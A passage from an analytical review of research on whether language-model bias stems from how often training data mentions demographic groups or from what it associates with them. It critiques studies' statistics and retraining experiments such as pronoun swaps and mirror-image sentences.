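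Black men are an exception. The median name for Black men appeared 12,138 times, nearly six times as often as the median name for white women. If rarity led to hostility, GPT-2's text about Black men should be less negative than its text about white women. But in Esiobu and colleagues' results for GPT2-XL, 18% of continuations about Black men had negative regard, compared with 14% for white women. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts used descriptions such as "Black" rather than names, and some of the names may also be surnames or ordinary words.

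Frequency has clearer effects on how models process names. Wolfe and Caliskan found that models were more likely to keep common names whole (a correlation of up to 0.84 with frequency), and that the internal representations of common names varied more across sentences (a correlation as strong as −0.76 between frequency and similarity). Their evidence linking rarer names to unpleasant words was much weaker.

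Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, also found that a name's frequency directly affects a model's predictions in tests of commonsense reasoning about social situations. Predictions for less frequent names diverged from those for more frequent ones. This could make a model less reliable for people with unusual names, but the divergent predictions aren't necessarily unfavourable.

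*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what OLMo-7B, a model whose training data researchers could search, wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. It used the pre-training documents to judge whether the model had memorised a link between each item and the culture. The model's text included more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. The model also tended to produce extremely common items whatever the culture. Here mention frequency does predict the output, and the problem for rare cultures is generic or inaccurate text. The study didn't measure hostility.

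### Groups missing from generated stories

The representation explanation works best for omission. *Laissez-Faire Harms* analysed 500,000 short texts from five chat models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for stories about Americans in everyday situations without specifying race, and the researchers estimated race from the characters' first names. In stories where the characters had equal power, 71% to 84% of characters were white, depending on the model and the setting, and no other group exceeded 13%.

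White characters were overrepresented relative to their share of the US population, with median ratios from 1.25 to 1.34. The ratios for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander characters, both in workplace stories. Characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10.

These ratios compare the stories with the population rather than with the training data. If 80% of the names in the training text were typical of white people, a model that copied its corpus exactly would produce a similar excess. The results are therefore consistent with a frequency effect, but they don't measure one, and they can't show whether the models worsen the imbalance in the corpus.

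In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) argue that models amplify imbalances in their training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then identified the characters' religion or caste by hand. The stories heavily overrepresented the dominant groups relative to census figures, and religions other than Hinduism and Islam rarely appeared. Showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "another" or "a different" one only sometimes reduced the imbalance. Seth and colleagues describe this as a winner-take-all pattern, in which a group with a modest lead in the training data appears in nearly all the stories.

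Suppose, for example, that 80% of the relevant training text is about one group and 20% is about another, odds of 4 to 1. A model that reproduced those frequencies would write about the less-mentioned group in 20% of stories. If something in the model squared the odds, they would become 16 to 1, and that group would appear in only about 6% of stories. Mention frequency would still determine which group dominates, but the gap between the groups would be much wider than in the training text.

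Seth and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data may not be enough to correct the bias. This is plausible, but they inferred the make-up of the training data rather than counting it, so the amount of amplification is unknown. Extra data can still help despite amplification. In the example, raising the smaller group's share of the text from 20% to 30% would raise its share of stories from 6% to about 16%.

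Frequency in the training data explains much less about the roles that characters play. *Laissez-Faire Harms* also prompted models for stories in which one character has power over another or helps them, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. In the classroom stories, the name Maria appeared 550 times when the characters had equal standing, 364 times as the star student and 13,580 times as the struggling student. The counts for Sarah were 11,699, 10,925 and 5,939. A shortage of Marias in the training data could explain why the name is rare when the characters are equals, but not why it appears about 25 times as often for the struggling student, because the name's frequency in the training data is the same for every prompt.

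## Corpus associations: does what is said about a group predict the output?

The words that usually surround a name like Maria may explain the roles a model gives it. Researchers test this by counting which words occur near a group's name in a corpus, then checking whether a model's output follows the same pattern. In general English text, the output usually does, most clearly for gender and occupation. The main studies measure stereotypes rather than toxicity, so they are weaker evidence about why models write abusive text.

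### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, which can be a sentence, a fixed number of words or a whole document. Raw counts of co-occurrence favour common words, because a group that a corpus names constantly will appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

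PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*)) ]

P(*u*) and P(*v*) are the shares of sentences that contain each word, and P(*u*, *v*) is the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to chance. The table shows three invented groups in a corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, 10,000 of which contain "violent".

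| Group | Sentences naming the group | Of these, sentences with "violent" | Number expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 2.3 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | −1 |

Suppose "violent" appears with group A 20 times as often as with group B, but only B is associated with the word once we account for how often each group is mentioned. Group C is as rare as B. If rarity causes bias, a model should treat B and C alike. If associations cause it, the model should describe B as violent more often than A or C.

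PMI is unreliable for groups that are very rarely mentioned. For a group named in ten sentences, we would expect 0.1 sentences with "violent" by chance, so one such sentence gives a PMI of 3.3 and none gives minus infinity. Adding 1 to every count avoids the infinite value but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

### Women and men in 220 occupations

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the Dolma corpus with the output of OLMo 7B, the base model trained on it. Dolma has about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. They then counted gendered words such as "she" and "husband" in the sentences that named the occupation.

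They then had the model continue 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". They generated 50 continuations of each opening under each of four settings for choosing the next word, which produced about a million texts. They kept a text only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender.

Their stereotype score measures how far an occupation is from an even split. If women's share of the gendered words (or, for the model, of the texts kept) is *p*, the distance is

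½ × (|*p* − 0.5| + |(1 − *p*) − 0.5|) = |*p* − 0.5|

The score is the average distance from an even split across occupations, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. It was 0.25 in the corpus, equivalent to a 75–25 split in every occupation, and 0.35 in the model's output, equivalent to 85–15. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones in the corpus. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was generally lower in the corpus than among US workers.

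Thaler and colleagues measured amplification by subtracting women's share in the corpus from their share in the output for each occupation. The average difference was −8.52 percentage points. This measures something different from the stereotype score, as an invented example with two occupations shows.

| | Women's share of nurses | Women's share of engineers | Average change in women's share | Stereotype score |
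|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 70% | 20% | | 0.25 |
| Model that exaggerates both stereotypes | 80% | 10% | 0 points | 0.35 |
| Model that mentions women less in both jobs | 60% | 10% | −10 points | 0.25 |

OLMo's results look more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of every stereotype. If women's share had fallen by 8.52 points in every occupation, the stereotype score would have risen by about 0.06 or 0.07, most of the observed rise of 0.10, because the great majority of occupations already leaned male. In personal care and service jobs, which leaned female in the corpus, women's share fell by 5.63 points and the stereotype score fell from 0.08 to 0.02. But the shift was not uniform. Women's share fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, and rose by 2.69 points in cleaning.

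Some of the apparent amplification may also come from counting individual sentences in the corpus but whole texts in the output, with mixed-gender texts discarded.

Measuring distance from an even split mixes association with how often each gender is mentioned. Esiobu and colleagues found that male pronouns outnumbered female ones by a factor of 1.8 in Common Crawl. If male words outnumbered female words by that factor in every occupation, women's share would be about 36% and the stereotype score would be 0.14, even though no occupation was associated with either gender. So part of the 0.25 could come from the corpus mentioning women less often.

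Overall mention frequency can't explain the differences between occupations, though. The total number of female words in the corpus doesn't change with the occupation, but women's share is 84.8% for homemakers and about 13% in construction jobs. Thaler and colleagues found a strong correlation between women's share in the corpus and in the base model's output, whatever the prompt or setting. This is good evidence that association predicts which jobs a model gives to women, while mention frequency may help explain why it writes about women less overall.

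### Stereotyped sentences and the corpus

Gender and occupation are an easy case, because English text is full of gendered pronouns. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of stereotypes, including those about nationality, religion, race and disability. They used 3,783 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and two small models whose training data is public, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B.

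One pair consists of "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". For each pair, the researchers counted how often the relevant words appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own training data. They then calculated the difference in PMI, which for this pair is

PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

A positive difference means that the corpus favours the stereotype. The frequency of "Italy" appears in both terms, so it cancels out. If "lazy" and "diligent" appear near "Italy" equally often, but "lazy" is four times as common in the whole corpus, the difference is −2. This is because "diligent" appears near "Italy" more often, relative to its overall frequency, than "lazy" does.

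In other pairs, the group changes, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". One group may be much more common in the corpus than the other, so a simple correlation could reflect how often each group is mentioned rather than what it is associated with. Yahia and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which controls for other variables. These were the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the difference and the sum of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length.

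The researchers first replace every value with its rank among all the pairs, so that a few extreme values can't dominate the result. They then use the control variables to predict the rank of the PMI difference and, separately, the rank of the model's bias score. Finally, they correlate the errors of the two predictions. A positive correlation means that bias toward the stereotype tends to be stronger in the model where it is stronger in the corpus, after controlling for word frequency and length.

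For both models and both benchmarks, the partial correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 on, which is about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pre-training and 1.4% of the way through Pythia 1B's. In the finished base models, the partial correlation was positive and significant for most kinds of bias.

The controls are needed because a model can prefer the stereotyped sentence or its alternative before it has learned anything about any group. Before training, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the CrowS-Pairs items about gender and only 21% of those about religion. These preferences must come from the wording of the sentences and the model's random starting values, so a score below 50% for a particular religion or nationality doesn't show that a model favours it. The correlation with the corpus is better evidence of learned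 bias, because it was absent before training.

It is less clear how much of the bias the corpus explains. Yahia and colleagues plot the correlations but do not give their values. Statistical significance is little help, because with 1,677 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 from StereoSet, a correlation of about 0.05 would be significant. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.05 would account for 0.25% of the variance left after the controls, and even one of 0.3 would leave 91% unexplained.

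A small correlation wouldn't prove that associations are unimportant. Both measures are crude, and noise in them lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. The PMI difference covers only a few words from each sentence, and a count of "Italy" near "lazy" would include "Italy's lazy summer afternoons" and "Italians are not lazy in Italy". The bias score for a single pair shows which sentence the model prefers but not how strongly.

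Yahia and colleagues suggest that models acquire stereotypes through the same process as language in general. As evidence, they report that OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score and its ability to predict the last word of a passage rose together during pre-training, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 over different periods. Their suggestion is plausible, but any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be highly correlated over time. The comparison across sentence pairs is stronger evidence because it relates specific stereotypes to specific text.

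### An apparent contradiction in hospital notes

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) seems to show the opposite in a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes. The audit took 98 sentences from the notes, added descriptions such as "black female", and hid one word. For example, it measured the probability the model assigned to "agitated" in "The [group] patient became ___ when attempts were made to reposition them". It compared each of seven groups with white men, then checked whether the same word was more or less common in notes about patients of that race.

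Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the corpus, as did 12 of the 15 for Black patients, and concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias. For instance, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

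The number 32 appears to be wrong, because the audit lists only 17 significant results. Counting eight words for each of the three racial groups, significant or not, and adding eight significant results about words such as "requested" and "agreed" exactly reproduces the audit's totals for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. But leaving out the non-significant comparisons doesn't weaken the pattern. Of the 17 significant results, 16 can be compared with the published corpus rates, and 13 of those contradict them. The other result concerns white women, for whom there is no separate corpus rate.

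The more serious problem is that those rates seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which is what a sample of 2,100 tokens would produce if each word appeared between zero and eight times. The rates for Hispanic patients fit a sample of 2,400 tokens, those for Black patients 13,000 and those for white patients 89,000. The table gives the counts these figures imply for words to which the model assigned a lower probability for Black patients.

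| Word | Groups with a significantly lower probability | Implied count in notes about Black patients | Count expected at the rate for white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| agitated | Black men and women | 6 | 5.7 |
| agreed | Black men and women | 7 | 6.7 |
| declined | Black men and women | 11 | 7.7 |
| requested | Black men and women | 11 | 5.8 |
| refused | Black women | 20 | 10.1 |

The audit treats any difference in the corpus as a pattern that the model's output could match or contradict. For "agitated" and "agreed", the difference is less than one occurrence, yet these two words account for four of the contradictions. Only "refused" shows a large difference, and "requested" a moderate one. The published rates are also inconsistent, with "compliance" more common for Black patients than for white patients in one place (7.69 against 5.17) and less common in another (6.43 against 8.21).

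The tests of the model's probabilities are also small, with reported statistics that imply about 5 to 20 sentences per comparison. With so many words and groups, some results will also be significant by chance. If the audit tested the 12 words in its table of corpus rates on all seven groups, it ran 84 tests, and about four would fall below the 5% threshold even if the model treated all groups alike.

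Soetan reports that all 17 results survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard way to limit false findings. This method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p* ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

Every result up to that point counts as significant. The largest of the 17 *p*-values was 0.050, which meets the condition only if the correction covered those 17 tests alone. Applying the correction after discarding the non-significant results defeats its purpose. If it covered 84 tests, only four results would remain significant: the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and women. Since "agreed" was about equally common in the two sets of notes, only the results for "requested" would still count as contradictions.

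Larger samples wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the audit measures association differently from the other studies. It groups notes by the race in a patient's hospital record. A note can describe a Black patient refusing treatment without containing the word "Black", and the model can't learn to link that word with refusal from such a note. ClinicalBERT was also trained on general text before hospital notes, so it may have learned associations there. The results don't show that the model created the bias.

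### Disease in text and in the population

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, measured how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in The Pile, a large mixed corpus used to train Pythia. They compared these frequencies with how strongly models link the same diseases and groups. They also compared both with the actual prevalence of the diseases in US demographic groups and found discrepancies.

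Comparing a model's estimates with real prevalence, as well as with the corpus, helps to show whether the model is just repeating its training text. If, for example, 30% of people with a disease are Black but 60% of the sentences linking the disease to a race mention Black patients, an estimate near 60% reflects the text, while one near 30% means the model has somehow corrected for it. If the two percentages were equal, the estimate couldn't show which had happened. They are likely to differ if writers mention a patient's race mainly when they consider it medically relevant.

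Raw counts can distort a comparison like this, because the group a corpus names most often may have the highest count for nearly every disease, even those more common in another group. PMI, or comparing each group's share across diseases, would correct for this.

### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. The ClinicalBERT audit has too little data to outweigh the others, and there are also reasons why associations might predict the output better in some settings than in others.

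Studies differ in how close two words must be to count as associated. Thaler and colleagues required the occupation and the gendered word to be in the same sentence, and Yahia and colleagues used a window of 40 words on each side. Soetan counted words anywhere in a patient's notes. If a note begins "58-year-old Black man" and reports two pages later that "the patient refused medication", a sentence-level count would not link "Black" with "refused", but a document-level count would. Language models can use distant context, so short windows may miss relevant associations. But long documents mention many people and subjects, and most of their words have nothing to do with the group.

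Specialist text may also carry different associations from general text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on an 89-billion-token healthcare corpus and tested on decisions about prescribing opioids. The models overprescribed for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. A corpus sample from the wrong domain could therefore predict a model's output badly even if associations in the training data fully explained that output. This matters especially for models like ClinicalBERT that learn from general text first and specialist text later.

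Race is harder to study than gender because most sentences about a person don't mention it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) studied image models trained on captioned pictures and predicted 60% to 70% of their gender bias from how often each gender appeared with particular concepts in the training data. Its results for race were inconclusive because too few concepts appeared with non-white people. This underrepresentation makes the cause of bias harder to identify, but is not evidence that it causes the bias.

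There is even less evidence on hostile text. Köksal and colleagues (2023) used sentiment analysis to study nationality and ethnicity in part of BERT's training data. Thaler and colleagues cite this work as one of the first direct links between training data and bias. None of the larger studies compared how often mentions of a group in the training data are hostile with how often a model's text about that group is hostile.

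### Why a correlation with the corpus doesn't show causation

Because language models learn from their training text, an association found in both the corpus and the output plausibly passed from one to the other. Yahia and colleagues found that the correlation appears only after training begins, which supports this explanation and rules out the possibility that the correlation comes entirely from the wording of the test sentences. The finding doesn't identify which features of the text the model learned from.

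A co-occurrence count may be a proxy for many other patterns. Sentences in which "she" appears near "nurse" also tend to contain women's first names, descriptions of caring, and references to a particular kind of workplace. If the model relied on those other patterns, removing every "she" near "nurse" might change its output very little. Associations can also be indirect. A corpus might never call a group violent but often mention it near "prison", a word that appears near "violent" elsewhere. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites evidence that such indirect links influence bias, and counting how often the group's name appears near "violent" would not detect them.

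Large English corpora share many of the same stereotypes, and so do the people who write benchmark sentences. Pythia's preferences might therefore correlate with associations in OLMo 2's corpus about as well as with those in its own. Yahia and colleagues compared each model only with its own corpus, so their results can't show whether the counts in that corpus matter. If those counts don't matter, correcting a few associations might have little effect, because the same stereotypes would remain in other forms throughout the text.

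The way to test whether an association in the training data affects a model's output is to change the association and train a model on the altered text. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions. The swap changes which gender appears with a job but not the number of documents about the job.

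## Controlled experiments: retraining models on altered data

Most retraining experiments change both how often the training text mentions a group and what it says about the group. Even so, the results suggest that changing what the text says alters the stereotypes and negative text the model produces, while changing how often it mentions a gender mainly alters how often the model mentions that gender.

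### Swapping pronouns partway through training

Gender is the easiest identity to alter in training data, because swapping "he" and "she" leaves the rest of a sentence intact. In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues (2023) swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pre-training. According to *Rewriting History*, this reduced the models' gender bias.

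*Rewriting History* tested a similar swap on versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It measured bias as how much more accurately a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to when the sentence fits a gender stereotype than when it contradicts one. The test used 783 pairs of sentences from WinoBias, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he".

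The researchers selected the pairs for which a partly trained model gave the right answer only when the sentence fitted the stereotype. In the text the model had just learned from, they found the documents that mentioned the stereotyped professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They then repeated that stretch of training on the altered text, starting from the same saved copy of the model and keeping the documents in the same order.

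| Model | Stereotyped gender of the professions | Sentence pairs targeted | Training steps repeated | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Male | 82 | 500 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Female | 91 | 500 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Male | 29 | 150 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Female | 18 | 150 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, although the swap changed fewer than 1% of tokens. It fell more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with.

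A model will have shown bias on some of the chosen pairs only by chance, so the researchers also repeated the training on the original text, with three runs for each version. Even runs on identical text gave slightly different results, which they attribute to unavoidable randomness when training is split across many processors.

The swap mainly changes association, but it also makes one gender more common overall. In the reconstruction of BERT's corpus by Trhlik and colleagues, male terms make up 1.83% of the text and female terms 1.30%. If OLMo 2's text is similar, changing 0.6% of it from male to female terms would leave more female terms than male ones. This shift is unlikely to explain the result, because in WinoBias the model has to choose which of two professions a given pronoun refers to. Using "she" more often in documents about developers would favour the developer over the designer,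 but using it more often throughout the corpus wouldn't.

For the 1B model, the altered stretch was about 0.03% of pre-training and ended 0.3% of the way through. The experiment therefore shows that, early in training, recent text affects bias, but it does not show how much of the effect would remain in the finished model. The Pythia experiment is more relevant to finished models because its swap came near the end of training.

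### Adding mirror-image sentences

An earlier method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds altered text to the corpus. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) copied Wikipedia sentences that contained a gendered word and swapped the word in each copy, so "the man who pioneered the church" also appeared as "the woman who pioneered the church". They trained BERT and ALBERT, a related model with fewer parameters, from scratch on the original sentences and the copies together. This evens out both how often the text mentions each gender and what it says about them.

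For comparison, they trained BERT further without swapping any words but with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The table shows the results for the largest version of BERT. On every measure, zero means no gendered pattern.

| Measure | Original | Mirror-image sentences | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking "she" to professions with more women (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
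| Rating "woman" as closer than "man" to those professions (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Gendered completions after terms such as "the poetess" (average number) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gendered completions after first names (average number) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Gender gap in recognising occupations from biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The mirror-image sentences reduced bias most on tests that used words from the swap list. They hardly affected completions after first names, which weren't on the list, so removing an association from some words for a group can leave it attached to others. Dropout lowered three of the bias measures more than the mirror-image sentences did. How much bias a model learns from a text therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

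Webster and colleagues also tried training existing models further on only the swapped sentences. This sometimes overcorrected, and the models linked professions to the opposite gender from the one in the original text. This reversal is good evidence that the text caused the association, because weakening the model's gender knowledge in general would only have moved the correlation towards zero.

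They then tested whether the benefits extended to words they hadn't swapped. They swapped only first names beginning with A to M, then measured gendered completions for both these names and those beginning with N to Z.

| Replacement name | Gendered completions, A–M | Gendered completions, N–Z |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 |
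| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Webster and colleagues took the improvement for N to Z as a sign that the method weakens the model's associations with gender itself, not just with particular names. But the improvement is small, and the same-gender results complicate this reading. Replacing Maria with another woman's name keeps the link between women and the sentence, yet it reduced gendered completions for A to M as much as using a man's name did. So some of the reduction must come from something other than rebalancing gender, such as weaker links between individual names and particular contexts, or the extra training.

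Adding mirror-image sentences also makes the corpus longer, by about 59% in the small corpus that Trhlik and colleagues used. To control for the added length, they trained a model on a corpus lengthened by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The mirror-image sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. The mirror-image result was similar across four random seeds.

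### Changing only the balance of men and women

In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) changed the balance of gender in training data without rewriting any sentences. They collected 2 million sentences that mentioned only men and 2 million that mentioned only women from news articles, then did the same with books. They trained BERT and ALBERT further on 11 mixtures, from entirely female to entirely male, keeping the total number of sentences the same. Because they chose the sentences at random, the mixtures differed in how often they mentioned each gender, with little or no change on average in what they said about it.

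In sentences such as "___ is a writer", where the occupation has no strong gender stereotype, the models gave "he" a higher probability as the share of male sentences in the training data rose. When there were equal numbers of male and female sentences, "he" and "she" each had a probability of about 0.5. Before this training, BERT had given "he" a probability of 0.48 and "she" 0.28, and ALBERT had given them 0.64 and 0.22. When one gender supplied more than 80% of the sentences, the models' predictions were skewed towards that gender even more than the data was.

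Scores on stereotype benchmarks followed the mixture much less closely. The share of male sentences correlated with the bias score at 0.22 to 0.37 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.22 to 0.31 on StereoSet. With 11 models, a correlation has to be about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the five measures Kaneko and colleagues tested reached that, in one model on one of the two sets of text.

They treat the low correlations as evidence that the benchmarks are inaccurate. The correlations could also be low because a model that has read more about men may prefer the male version of a sentence whether or not it fits a stereotype, and these preferences would partly cancel out in the score. In that case, how often the training data mentions each gender would affect which gender the model writes about but have little effect on how stereotyped its output is.

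### Different corpora and different random seeds

Changing an entire corpus could have larger effects than changing pronouns, but it is harder to tell what caused them, partly because models trained on the same text can differ in bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. Neither how often the text mentioned groups nor what it associated with them could explain the differences between these models.

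On CrowS-Pairs, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, a difference of 3.9 points. For pairs about physical appearance, the range was 45.8% to 65.3%, a difference of 19.4 points. The small number of physical appearance pairs explains much of this contrast. Judging from the percentages, the benchmark has 72 pairs about physical appearance and 320 about gender. In both categories, the highest-scoring model chose the stereotyped sentence in 14 more pairs than the lowest-scoring one, but 14 pairs are 19.4% of 72 and 4.4% of 320.

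They also compared 25 models of about 1 billion parameters, trained with the same seed on different corpora, most of them large collections of English web text. The table compares the standard deviations of the scores because a range tends to widen with the number of models.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Standard deviation across 10 seeds (points) | Standard deviation across 25 corpora (points) |
|---|---|---|
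| Physical appearance | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Disability | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Nationality | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Race or colour | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Age | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| All pairs | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Changing the training corpus affected bias more than changing the random seed did for gender, religion and sexual orientation, but not for race, nationality, disability or physical appearance. This comparison is rough because the models with different seeds were smaller and were trained on another corpus. It also doesn't show that training data is unimportant for racial stereotypes, since all 25 corpora may contain similar ones.

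### What one retraining run can show

Variation between seeds limits what researchers can conclude from a single run on each corpus. If one run's score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. For the overall CrowS-Pairs score, *s* is 1.2 points, so the difference has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and two models trained on the same corpus will differ by up to about 3.4 points 95% of the time. That range is about 2.3 points for StereoSet and 16 points for the CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance.

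Many of the differences between corpora are smaller than this. For example, a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma 1.7, two large web-based corpora, produced a StereoSet score of 63.5%, compared with 61.9% for DCLM-Baseline alone and 61.0% for Dolma alone. This is weak evidence that combining the corpora created bias that neither would have caused separately, because the difference from DCLM-Baseline is well within the variation between seeds, the difference from Dolma is barely outside it, and the mixture was the highest-scoring of the five proportions tested.

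Tests that remove one source from Dolma have the same problem. Leaving out Reddit, computer code alone, code together with mathematics, or a set of instructions and answers changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score by at most 0.9 points and the StereoSet score by at most 0.6. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, while the race scores moved in opposite directions. Since each model was trained with only one seed, these patterns could easily be due to chance.

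The corpora seem to make some difference overall. If all 25 models had been trained on one corpus with different seeds, their CrowS-Pairs scores would probably have spanned about 4.8 points. The actual scores spanned 7.8 points, from 52.0% to 59.8%. But the corpora differ in topic, style and quality as well as in how often they mention each group and what they say about it, so the spread can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

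More training runs would help detect differences between corpora. The formula for the number of prompts in a test also applies to the number of runs. Detecting a 2-point difference in the overall CrowS-Pairs score would take about six runs on each corpus, and detecting a 5-point difference for physical appearance would take about 22. This is expensive for large models, which is one reason to use small ones.

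### Removing hostile text

Trhlik and colleagues used small models partly because each takes about 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Automatic classifiers labelled about 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus as toxic or hateful. In one experiment, they deleted all these sentences and trained a new model. As a control, they deleted the same number of other sentences.

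Both deletions slightly worsened the model's language ability, but removing the toxic sentences reduced bias, measured as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, much more. This is hard to reconcile with the view that bias comes from too few mentions, because deleting sentences can't increase how often a corpus mentions any group. The deletion instead changed the overall content of the remaining mentions.

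In another version, Trhlik and colleagues had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences without the toxicity while keeping their meaning, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the larger model may have introduced new biases. The instruction to preserve meaning could also be responsible, since a polite sentence can express the same stereotype as a rude one. They used several random seeds only for the experiment with mirror-image sentences, so the results about toxic text are less certain.

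They also trained a model on text in which another program had randomly changed references to race and gender. This reduced bias more than the gender swaps alone and slightly improved the model's language performance. Random changes tend to equalise how often each group appears and with which topics, so the experiment can't show which of these two changes reduced the bias.

### Web text, Wikipedia and medical text

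Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, measured negative text about a much wider range of groups. They trained four sizes of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Common Crawl web pages, Wikipedia, or both. Each model completed sentences such as "Muslim people are ___" for about 50 identities, and a classifier measured how negative the completions were.

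Models trained on web pages produced the most negative completions, models trained on Wikipedia produced the least negative, and models trained on both fell in between. Typical words included "stupid" and "insane" from the models trained on web pages, and "injured" and "wounded" from those trained on Wikipedia. For almost every identity, the training sentences that mentioned it were also more negative on the web pages than in Wikipedia.

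This supports the view that what a corpus says about a group affects the output, for negative text as well as job stereotypes. However, Ali and colleagues used the same classifier on the training text and the output, so its mistakes could make the two look more alike than they are. They also didn't control for how often each group was mentioned, and the two sources may well mention some groups at different rates.

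Cleaner text was not better on every measure. Gender stereotypes about occupations were somewhat stronger in larger models trained on Wikipedia, but seemed to weaken with size in models trained on web pages. Masculine pronouns occurred with "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often in Wikipedia than on the web pages. A developer who switched from web pages to Wikipedia might therefore reduce insults but increase gender stereotyping.

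*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, which compares medical and general corpora, shows that models trained on the same text can even have opposite biases. The researchers trained three kinds of model, based on GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, on each of three corpora. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. The researchers gave them descriptions of patients in pain and compared the probability of each drug with and without a mention of the patient's ethnicity, age or gender. They then subtracted the number of drugs that the mention made significantly less likely from the number it made significantly more likely.

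The Llama model trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, tended to overprescribe opioids to Middle Eastern and North African patients, while the other two models trained on FineWeb tended to underprescribe. The GPT-2 models trained on FineWeb and on medical text underprescribed opioids to women, while most other models overprescribed pain relief to them.

Neither mention frequency nor association can explain these reversals, because the models were trained on the same corpus. Differences in design could be responsible, but so could chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind on each corpus. The measure also counts drugs regardless of how much each one changed, so slight shifts in several drugs can outweigh a large shift in one.

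### Balancing data for a toxicity classifier

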